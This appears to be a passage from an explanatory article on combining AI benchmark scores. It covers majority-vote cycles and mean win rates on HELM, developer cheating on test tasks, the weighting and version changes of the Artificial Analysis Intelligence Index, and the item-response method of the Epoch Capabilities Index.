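| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore wins one comparison 2 to 1 and loses the other 1 to 2, so a majority vote gives no first place. The mean win rate does not separate them either, because each model comes first on one metric, second on another and last on the third, which gives all three a mean win rate of 0.5.

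Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they counted a subject if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three of 22 models. Each subject therefore had up to about 30,000 chances to show a cycle (20 sets of three metrics times 1,540 sets of three models). Some of the differences are also so small that few users would choose a model based on them. For example, an MMLU answer is a single letter, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on length by an average of 0.17 bytes.

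Cycles are rarer in a typical comparison. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 combinations of metrics on each of the 57 subjects, which gives 198,702 small elections. The majority order was consistent in 93.7% of them, against 66.6% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. Cycles are more likely with more models. With three metrics, the majority order was consistent in 98.3% of elections between three models and in 80% of those between nine.

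For the second failure, they took the 15 most accurate models in each subject and ordered them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, again a form of Borda count. Then they added one more model. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 changed the top five as follows.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
| 2 | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-4 (November 2023) |
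| 3 | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5 |
| 4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |

Adding Llama-2 doesn't change the accuracy ranks of the other 15 models, because it is less accurate than all of them. But it answers faster than Claude 3 Opus and more slowly than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus drops a place on time and GPT-3.5 doesn't. Over three metrics, that worsens the average rank of Claude 3 Opus by at least a third of a place, which puts it behind two models it had led, even though the answers of all three are unchanged. Llama-2 itself finishes last.

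Swaps of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Again the count is generous, since 15 models form 105 pairs and a subject counts if just one pair swaps. Many models also start out tied or nearly tied, because an average of three ranks moves in steps of a third. The finding is a good reason not to trust the order of closely ranked models, but it does not show that adding a weak model can lift a poor one to the top.

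### When the rankings fit together

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule only if the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics produce only some of them. *Beyond Arrow* therefore examines which patterns of rankings let the majority rule give a consistent order and meet Arrow's other conditions.

In the best-known pattern, called single-peaked, the models can be lined up in a single order so that on every metric one model does best and the models on each side of it do steadily worse the further away they are. For example, if the models are lined up by size, the smallest may be best on speed, a large one on accuracy, and one in between on a third metric. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule never produces a cycle if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd.

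On the subject of human aging, the three metrics rank three OpenAI models as follows:

- accuracy: GPT-4 (November), GPT-4 (June), GPT-3.5
- time: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (June), GPT-4 (November)
- length: GPT-4 (June), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (November)

As in formal logic, each metric ranks a different model first. But the models can be placed in a line, with the June version of GPT-4 between the November version and GPT-3.5, so that on every metric, models score lower the further they are from the top one. The June version beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats the November version on two of the three, so there is a clear order.

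With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if and only if at least one model never comes last, because that model can be placed in the middle of the line. On human aging, the June version of GPT-4 never comes last. On formal logic, GPT-4 is last on time, Qwen1.5 on length and GPT-3.5 on accuracy, so no ordering of the models makes the rankings single-peaked.

Two other patterns are also harmless. In the group-separable pattern, any set of three or more models contains a smaller group that each metric ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest of the set, though metrics may differ on which. As with single-peaked rankings, the guarantee holds only for an odd number of metrics. In the other pattern, which *Beyond Arrow* calls distance-restricted, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

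Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects. Single-peaked rankings alone held throughout in 40.9%. That figure was 99% for combinations with only accuracy metrics and 33.1% for those that included time or length. HELM's accuracy metrics here differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they accept around the right answer. The patterns thus almost always hold when the metrics measure the same thing, but hold much less often when the metrics conflict, which is when readers most need help combining them.

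Even without any of these patterns, one model may still be a clear winner. Gordienko and colleagues also used OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets on which they compared seven older kinds of classifier by accuracy, training time and test time. None of the datasets was single-peaked and only four were group-separable, yet the majority rule gave a full, consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one classifier beat every other, although the rest of the ranking contained a cycle. When there is no such winner, they advise reporting the smallest group in which each model beats every model outside it. Users can then choose from that group by what matters most to them, such as accuracy.

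The same tension appears when tasks are the voters. As Gordienko and colleagues summarise it, *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* (2024), by Zhang and Hardt, applies Arrow's theorem to multi-task suites and points to a trade-off between the diversity of a suite and the stability of its ranking. If every task ranks the models in the same order, that order is the overall ranking under any sensible rule and a new model cannot disturb it, but one task would have been enough. If the tasks disagree, two models can each win some of them, and a new model that lands between the two on a few tasks can change which of them ranks higher. HELM's builders aimed for breadth from the start, so some instability under a win rate followed from their design.

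### Training on the test tasks

The case for the mean win rate is based on a different threat, that a developer trains a model on the test questions. Outsiders can seldom prove this because companies keep their training data secret. Gordienko and colleagues ran their rigging study on HELM's MMLU data as well as on BIG-Bench Hard. They assume that the model gets a perfect score on the tasks its developer cheats on and that all other scores, including those of other models, stay the same. The table shows how many tasks the median model's developer would have to cheat on to bring it to first place.

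| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | HELM's MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Majority, task by task | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A simple example shows why a cheating model must train on many more tasks to lead by mean win rate than by arithmetic mean. Suppose the leader scores 72 on each of the 24 tasks and beats 95% of the other models, while the cheating model scores 40 and beats half of them. If the cheating model trains on 13 tasks and gets perfect scores on them, its average rises to (13 × 100 + 11 × 40) / 24 = 72.5, just above the leader's. Each perfect score is 28 points higher than the leader's, which makes up for the tasks on which the model is still poor. Its mean win rate would be only (13 × 1 + 11 × 0.5) / 24 = 0.77. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so a perfect score puts the model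 only 0.05 ahead of the leader on that task. The cheating model has to train on 22 tasks to pass the leader, with a mean win rate of 0.96.

However, developers of models near the top are more likely to cheat than the developer of the median model, because they have more to gain from a few extra points. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of the models (about 44) could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.49% (about 22) under the mean win rate, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under the arithmetic mean and only one under the win rate, and that one must be the model already in first place. The win rate still protects better against cheating near the top, but the evidence there is weaker than the medians suggest.

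Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is computationally hard in general. This offers little practical protection, because they solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards with standard software, and a developer could do the same. Their assumptions make cheating look more effective than it may be, since training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may harm other skills.

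Perlitz and colleagues call the win rate easy to game, while the rigging study finds it the hardest to game. Both can be right because the studies consider different ways of cheating. In the rigging study, the developer raises the model's own scores while the list of models stays fixed, whereas in the other case the developer adds near-copies to the list while the scores stay fixed. Near-copies don't affect an arithmetic mean, which uses only the model's own scores, but in a mean one perfect score can make up for several poor ones. The win rate limits how much a perfect score is worth by comparing it with other models' scores, but that comparison also makes it vulnerable to near-copies.

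Which weakness matters more depends on who decides which models are included. CRFM chose and ran the models on HELM itself, so it could keep out many near-copies much more easily than it could detect leaked questions. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, and many were close variants of one another, so a win rate there would have been much more vulnerable to near-copies.

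If win rates were calculated against a fixed list of reference models, adding a new model would not change the other models' scores. A perfect score on one task would still count for at most one win against each reference model. However, the benchmark's builder would have to choose the list, and a different list could produce a different ranking.

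## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: chosen weights and changing tasks

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages metrics that measure different things, which HELM's builders hesitated for years to do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and sells analysis of them, converts each result to a scale from 0 to 100 and gives it a hand-chosen weight. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine evaluations, nearly all in English text. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

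### Nine evaluations in four categories

Each of the four categories has a weight of 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Tasks | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | office projects that end in reports, spreadsheets or slides | 91 | Elo rating | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across simulated business software | 657 | share of objectives met, or 0 after a forbidden action | 5% |
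| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 100 | share of answers that meet every criterion | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real open-source software | 132 | weighted checklist, or 0 if an essential check fails | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical jobs on a computer's command line | 66 | share of attempts that pass every test | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | research workflows on the command line | 70 | share of attempts that pass every test | 15% |
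| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | research-level physics problems | 40 | share of attempts with the right answer | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions | 3,000 | accuracy (10%) and 1 minus the hallucination rate (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | expert-level academic questions | 1,000 | share of right answers | 10% |

A percentage therefore means something different in almost every row. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, or about 13 each. A model that meets each criterion 90% of the time, with its failures spread at random, would meet all of them on about 26% of tasks. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, but a model that meets nine of ten objectives and breaks a rule, for example by changing a record it should have left alone, gets 0.

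A model's score on a single evaluation can depend heavily on the metric. On AutomationBench-AA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 by the index's metric in September 2026, but it met every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the tasks. Using this stricter metric would have lowered its index score by 1.3 points.

Individual tasks also count for different amounts, as they did in SuperGLUE. One CritPt physics problem is worth 0.25 index points and one HLE-Diamond exam question is worth 0.01, so a CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

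AA-Omniscience supplies two numbers, a model's accuracy and 1 minus its hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, which also include partial answers and admissions that it doesn't know. A model that declines all 3,000 questions has a hallucination rate of 0 and earns 5 index points. One that answers 90% correctly and gets the rest wrong has a hallucination rate of 100% and earns 9.

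This combination can reward a model more for declining a question than for answering it correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. If the model declined to answer 1% of the questions instead of getting them wrong, its index score would rise by 0.15 points. Answering them correctly would raise the score by 0.14 points. Declining lowers the hallucination rate more because the rate's denominator includes declined questions but not correct answers.

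### From an Elo rating to index points

AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, rather than a percentage. For each task, judge models check each submission against a list of pass/fail criteria and also compare pairs of submissions, once for analytical quality and once for presentation. A fixed rule then compares the pass/fail results of two submissions and picks a winner, which counts as a simulated match. A statistical model fits the ratings to the simulated matches and the judges' comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

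The company converts the combined rating into a share of the 15 available index points:

index points = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

It limits the fraction to the range from 0 to 1, so ratings below 500 earn nothing and ratings above 2500 earn the full 15. A gain of 100 Elo is worth 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort is the anchor, with a rating fixed at 1000, which is worth 3.75 points. (Effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.)

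The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists ratings of 1781 for Fable 5.2 and 1659 for Muse Wonder, which convert to 9.6 and 8.7 points. AA-Briefcase thus accounts for 0.9 of the 21 points separating the two models, although it has 15% of the weight.

The limits of 500 and 2500 work like the low and high scores in BIG-bench. If the upper limit were 2000, a gain of 100 Elo would add one point and Fable 5.2 would get 12.8 points. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change the limits as models improve.

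An Elo rating, like HELM's mean win rate, comes from comparisons with other models. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that later additions don't change it. Near-copies of a rival therefore cannot lower an existing score, but a new model's rating still depends on the models it is first compared with.

### Who chose the weights, and what they do

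Artificial Analysis sets the weights itself and has changed them often. In June 2026 it shifted weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it changed the index again to bring the tasks closer to real use and to make more of them private, so that developers cannot train on them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tasks with private questions or answers had 40% of the weight after that change and have 60% in version 5.0.1. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for errors.

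These are good reasons for preferring one kind of test to another, but they don't justify specific weights, such as counting scientific command-line work one and a half times as much as other command-line work.

An evaluation's weight is also a poor guide to how far it separates models. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough component scores to show roughly where the gain came from. The table assumes the current Elo conversion.

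| Component of version 4.3 | Weight | Change from Sol to Astra | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, 1 minus hallucination rate | 5% | 8 to 49 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 40 to 59 | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 Elo | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 60 to 69 | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 27 to 31 | 0.4 |
| Five other evaluations together | 45% | | about 0 |

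Two components with 15% of the weight supplied about two-thirds of the gain. The hallucination rate contributed the most, despite being one of the three components with the smallest weight, because it fell from 92% to 51% while most other scores moved by a few points. The grammar task in GLUE had outsized influence for a similar reason.

The choice of weights can also determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher. In Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on the index, but they score 52.0 and 59.1, respectively, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The table changes only the weight of Terminal-Bench and rescales the others in proportion, treating both totals as exactly 53.

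| Weight of Terminal-Bench | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| 10% (official) | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 20% | 52.9 | 53.7 |

The published totals are rounded, so the true gap at the official weight could be almost a point either way. But each step in the table moves the gap by about 0.8 points, and Artificial Analysis could have defended any of the three weights. Fable 5.1 was ahead on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra was ahead on the two evaluations new to the index, so a buyer who wants coding help should look at the coding scores. The index also leaves out price, which was $7.63 per task for Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for Astra.

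Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News quote Artificial Analysis's estimate that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on running some models more than ten times. That interval covers variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, but not variation from the choice of tasks. If the tasks in the four coding and science evaluations are a sample of all the tasks that could have been included, their small number alone gives the index a standard error of up to 1.5 points. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

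### Models as judges

Judge models help grade five of the nine evaluations, and those five carry 60% of the weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judges HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, and GPT-6 Luna judges FrontierCode alongside software tests. Programs grade the other four evaluations.

The judge model's discretion varies by benchmark. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, it compares an answer with a key. On GDP.pdf, it checks one criterion at a time without access to the source document or the identity of the model that wrote the answer. The presentation comparisons in AA-Briefcase are the most subjective of these tasks. For them, Artificial Analysis draws judges from a panel of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own model family. If judges do favour their own families, the panel spreads the advantage over three developers, but models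 from other developers, such as Meta or Alibaba, still do not benefit.

An update in August 2026 gives an idea of how much the judges matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older judges with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its agreement with human graders, and also updated one test of banking customer service. Although the models had not changed, their scores did. Most moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7, and the three leading models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each rose by two points after rounding. A nearly uniform rise leaves the order intact, but 2.7 points is more than the gap between first and third place at the time.

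The company also does business with the developers it ranks. It supported Anthropic by testing Fable 5.1 before release. This is a possible conflict of interest, but the company also has an incentive to rank models fairly, because customers who distrust the ranking have little use for its analysis. It publishes its prompts, weights and component scores, so outsiders can redo calculations like the ones above.

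### Replacing saturated tests

SuperGLUE kept the same eight tasks, and many models on its leaderboard ended up with scores near the top. Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models' scores on them no longer differ, and it did so five times in 2026.

| Version | Date | Removed | Added or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations), AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
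| 4.1 | June | IFBench (following precise instructions) | harder versions of Terminal-Bench, GDPval-AA and a customer service test |
| 4.2 | early September | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | the customer service test | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, hard subset of CritPt v2 |

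All ten evaluations in January's version have since been changed or removed. Even AA-Omniscience has a new set of questions, half as many as before, and its old and new scores are not directly comparable.

Saturation clearly explains some removals. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which left little room to separate it from a better model, and 52.0% on version 4.0. Because the benchmark has a weight of 10%, replacing version 2.1 with version 4.0 lowered the model's index score by 3.9 points. But saturation does not explain every removal. The best score on SciCode was 62.0% in September, a month before the company dropped it.

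The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the 70 problems, all of which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 16 of the other 40 scores 66% on the full set but 40% on the hard subset, which lowers its index score by 2.6 points for the same answers. As with SuperGLUE's selection against BERT, a model could get worse at the 30 deleted problems without its score changing.

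### Why scores from different versions do not compare

According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or below after version 4.0 came out in January. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 64.9 by June. A few days later, its score fell to 60 because version 4.1 had replaced version 4.0. The table shows the scores of five models across later versions. All scores are for the highest effort setting. The Claude Fable scores include a fallback to another Claude model for requests that trigger a safety filter.

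| Model | 4.1 (June) | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 and 5.0.1 (autumn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 | 50 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 | 51 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 61 | 47 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 53 | 57 |

The version 4.1 scores for Opus 5 and Sol come from the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The latest scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and *GPT-6 Astra*.

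Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5 in November. The 5-point difference is not meaningful, because the two models answered different questions under different weights. Fable 5.1 led Fable 5 by 4 points on version 4.1.1 and trails Fable 5.2 by 16 points on version 5. The real progress was therefore much larger than 5 points suggests, but the two gaps can't be added to get 20, because a point doesn't represent the same amount of progress on both versions.

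When the basket of goods in a price index changes, statisticians link the old series to the new one through a period in which they have prices for both baskets. This works poorly for the Intelligence Index because a version change can shift models' scores by different amounts. From version 4.1.1 to version 4.3, four models lost between 12 and 14 points, so a single correction would have been tolerable. After version 4.3, Fable 5.1 lost another 4 points and Astra gained 4, so no fixed number of points would correct the scores of both.

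The models' ranking also changed. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Fable 5.1 led the index, 5 points ahead of Sol, and a brief from the news site OODA Loop described Astra's performance on the version then in use as similar to Sol's. Version 4.2 came out the next day, with Astra 4 points above Sol. By 9 September, on version 4.3, Astra was 6 points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1. By late November, Astra was 8 points ahead of Fable 5.1.

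Some commenters on Hacker News concluded that Artificial Analysis had rushed to change the index because Astra's tie with Sol looked silly. One of them thought the old version was clearly bad but said "it's also unscientific to tweak it like this". The company said it had planned the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during several big releases, until the pace of new models made an interim update urgent.

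Artificial Analysis could not have built AA-Briefcase in a day, and it was already publishing results from it on 1 September, which supports its claim that the work was long under way. The company still chose when to switch, and anyone who bought a model based on the ranking in the first days of September would have seen a different leader by November. A builder can avoid suspicion about the timing by announcing the next version's date and contents before the models it will rank are released. Reporting the leading models' scores on both versions for a while would also show how much of each change was due to the new tests.

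Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which keeps one scale for models released years apart. It uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a change to harder tests need not look like a fall in ability. Under IRT, the data determine each test's influence, so the publisher no longer picks a percentage for it. The blogger datamager applied the same method to the company's published results and proposed three rules for a healthy set of tests. At least three tests should be too hard for the best models, none should carry more than 40% of the measurement, and a builder should replace any test likely to saturate within six months. In this analysis, only two tests were hard enough at the time.

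## The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating one ability from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on treating each score as evidence about one hidden quantity, the model's general ability. Epoch AI estimates the abilities that best account for all the scores together, rather than averaging the scores. Its *FAQ* compares the result to an IQ test, because it should reflect a broad ability that helps on many tasks.

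Epoch AI estimates ability from each benchmark's overall score, rather than from right and wrong answers to single questions as in classical item response theory, because question-level results are not available for many benchmarks. A whole suite can therefore serve as one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the original method, covers 38 benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Google DeepMind funded that paper and two Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but the index is Epoch AI's own product, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. By June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks.

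### From a score to an ability

The method links a model's ability to its score on a benchmark with one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

It has three parameters:

- C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D has an expected score of 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes D.

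Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
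| Points of capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For a model at 140 on WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4) = −0.432, and the formula gives a score of 39%. On ARC-AGI the product is −1.134, which gives 24%, or 25% with the unrounded slope. ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty, but a model at 165 would score about 98%, so a better model could score only slightly higher. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a much wider range.

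The formula also gives a capability estimate from a score. A score of p implies a capability of D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, so a score of 90% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 156, and the same score on WeirdML implies about 173.

On a given benchmark, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by a fixed factor, about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. In that sense the scale is linear, and a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the logistic curve, and a different curve would space the same models differently.

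### Comparing models that took different tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that share no test, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores | Estimated capability |
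|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | not run | 50 | 130 |
| Q | 88 | 27 | 57.5 | 150 |
| R | not run | 50 | 50 | 160 |

P scores 50 on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 130. Q scores 88 on the same test, which puts it 20 points higher, at 150. Q scores only 27 on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above Q's ability, at 160. R scores 50 on the hard test, so its ability is also 160. Under a plain average, P and R tie and Q ranks above both. With real data the slopes are also unknown, so linking the tests reliably requires many models that have taken both.

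This approach also deals with saturation. Epoch AI can add harder tests without dropping the old ones, and a test on which every new model scores 99% still helps estimate the ability of older models.

### The current fit

The 2025 version used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The current version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. Epoch AI first allows any capability within a wide range. A program then draws 4,000 combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring those that make the observed scores likely. A model's ECI is the mean of its 4,000 capability values, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation does not use the model's developer, release date or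 training cost.

Real scores rarely equal the expected score, so Epoch AI models the noise with a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. On a benchmark with a σ of 10 points, scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 points when it is 50%, by 6 when it is 90% and by 2 when it is 99%. Epoch AI estimates σ separately for each benchmark because some are noisier than others.

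These parameters determine how much each score counts, whereas Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand. Suppose that ARC-AGI and WeirdML both had a σ of 5 points. Near the middle of the scale, a typical error would shift the implied capability by about 1 point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 points on WeirdML. Weight falls with the square of this shift, so an ARC-AGI score there would get about seven times the weight of a WeirdML score. A test also loses influence as it saturates, without anyone removing it. At an expected ARC-AGI score of 98%, a typical error would shift the implied capability by 3.4 points, and the score would get only about a thirteenth of the weight it has at 50%.

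A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first moves scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation. If a model had perfect scores on ten easy tests and no other results, almost any high capability would fit the data equally well. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

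The fitted model leaves the scale undetermined, because expected scores stay the same if you add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double all the distances between them and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Their scores have no uncertainty by definition, and any other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them.

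### What the fit assumes

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's skills, an assumption that correlation studies have tested. It also assumes that the range from 0 to 100% means the same thing on every benchmark. On a four-option test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, and the formula would estimate its capability at about 140. Subtracting the chance level removes that problem, but faulty answer keys cause a similar one at the top of the range. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, even a perfect model would score about 90%, and the formula would estimate its capability at about 156 whether the true value was 160 or 180.

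Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it also takes results from leaderboards and developers' reports, where prompts and software tools vary. When a model had several results from different set-ups, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* kept the highest. Scores can differ widely between set-ups. The three scoring programs that Hugging Face compared gave LLaMA 65B MMLU scores ranging from 48.8 to 63.7. That gap would correspond to about 3 ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and nearly 8 on one with WeirdML's.

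The fit ignores missing scores, which is safe only if the reason a score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. A developer that publishes its five best results and leaves out five poor ones breaks that condition. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

The choice of benchmarks affects the result even without hand-set weights. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It excludes tests that produce Elo ratings because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the 2025 set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, so the "general capability" measured with that set is partly ability in those fields.

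### How well the estimates predict

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested the estimates in several ways, including a comparison with time horizons from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both figures, and then used the line to predict the time horizons of the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85).

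Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the combined estimate. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of the 18 did better, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at 0.97, but each of the six shared at most 13 models with METR's data. The combined estimate's 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because benchmark scores and time horizons both rise with release date, and any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate.

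In another test, the researchers hid a tenth of the benchmark scores at a time and predicted them from the others. The predictions had an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, which means they were typically off by about 10 percentage points. They are accurate enough to tell whether a model will do well or badly on a test, but not to pick between two models that differ by a few points on it. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% gave an R² of 0.87, so the exact shape of the curve barely affected these predictions.

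The researchers also checked how much the estimates depended on the choice of benchmarks. The best models had improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. When the researchers dropped random benchmarks and refitted 100 times, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the values lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This check only removes tests from the existing pool, so it cannot show whether a pool with more creative writing or office work would give a different rate.

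Developers may also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. To test this, the researchers compared nine recent benchmarks that leading labs had used in publicity with ten that they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the labs' benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. With so few benchmarks, the test could have detected only a strong effect, so it does not rule out a moderate one. Epoch AI now notes some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

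The method was less reliable at detecting sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. The estimated difficulties of the newest tests are also uncertain, and probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them.

### Why a specialised model can rank low

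The FAQ addresses the common complaint that a model can lead some benchmarks and still have a modest ECI. Suppose that three tests, one of them on coding, have the same difficulty (150), slope (0.1) and noise. A model built for programming scores 73% on the coding test, as expected at a capability of 160, but 38% on each of the others, as expected at 145. The single capability that best fits all three scores is about 150. Another model that scores 62% on all three tests gets 155 and ranks higher, although it is worse at programming.

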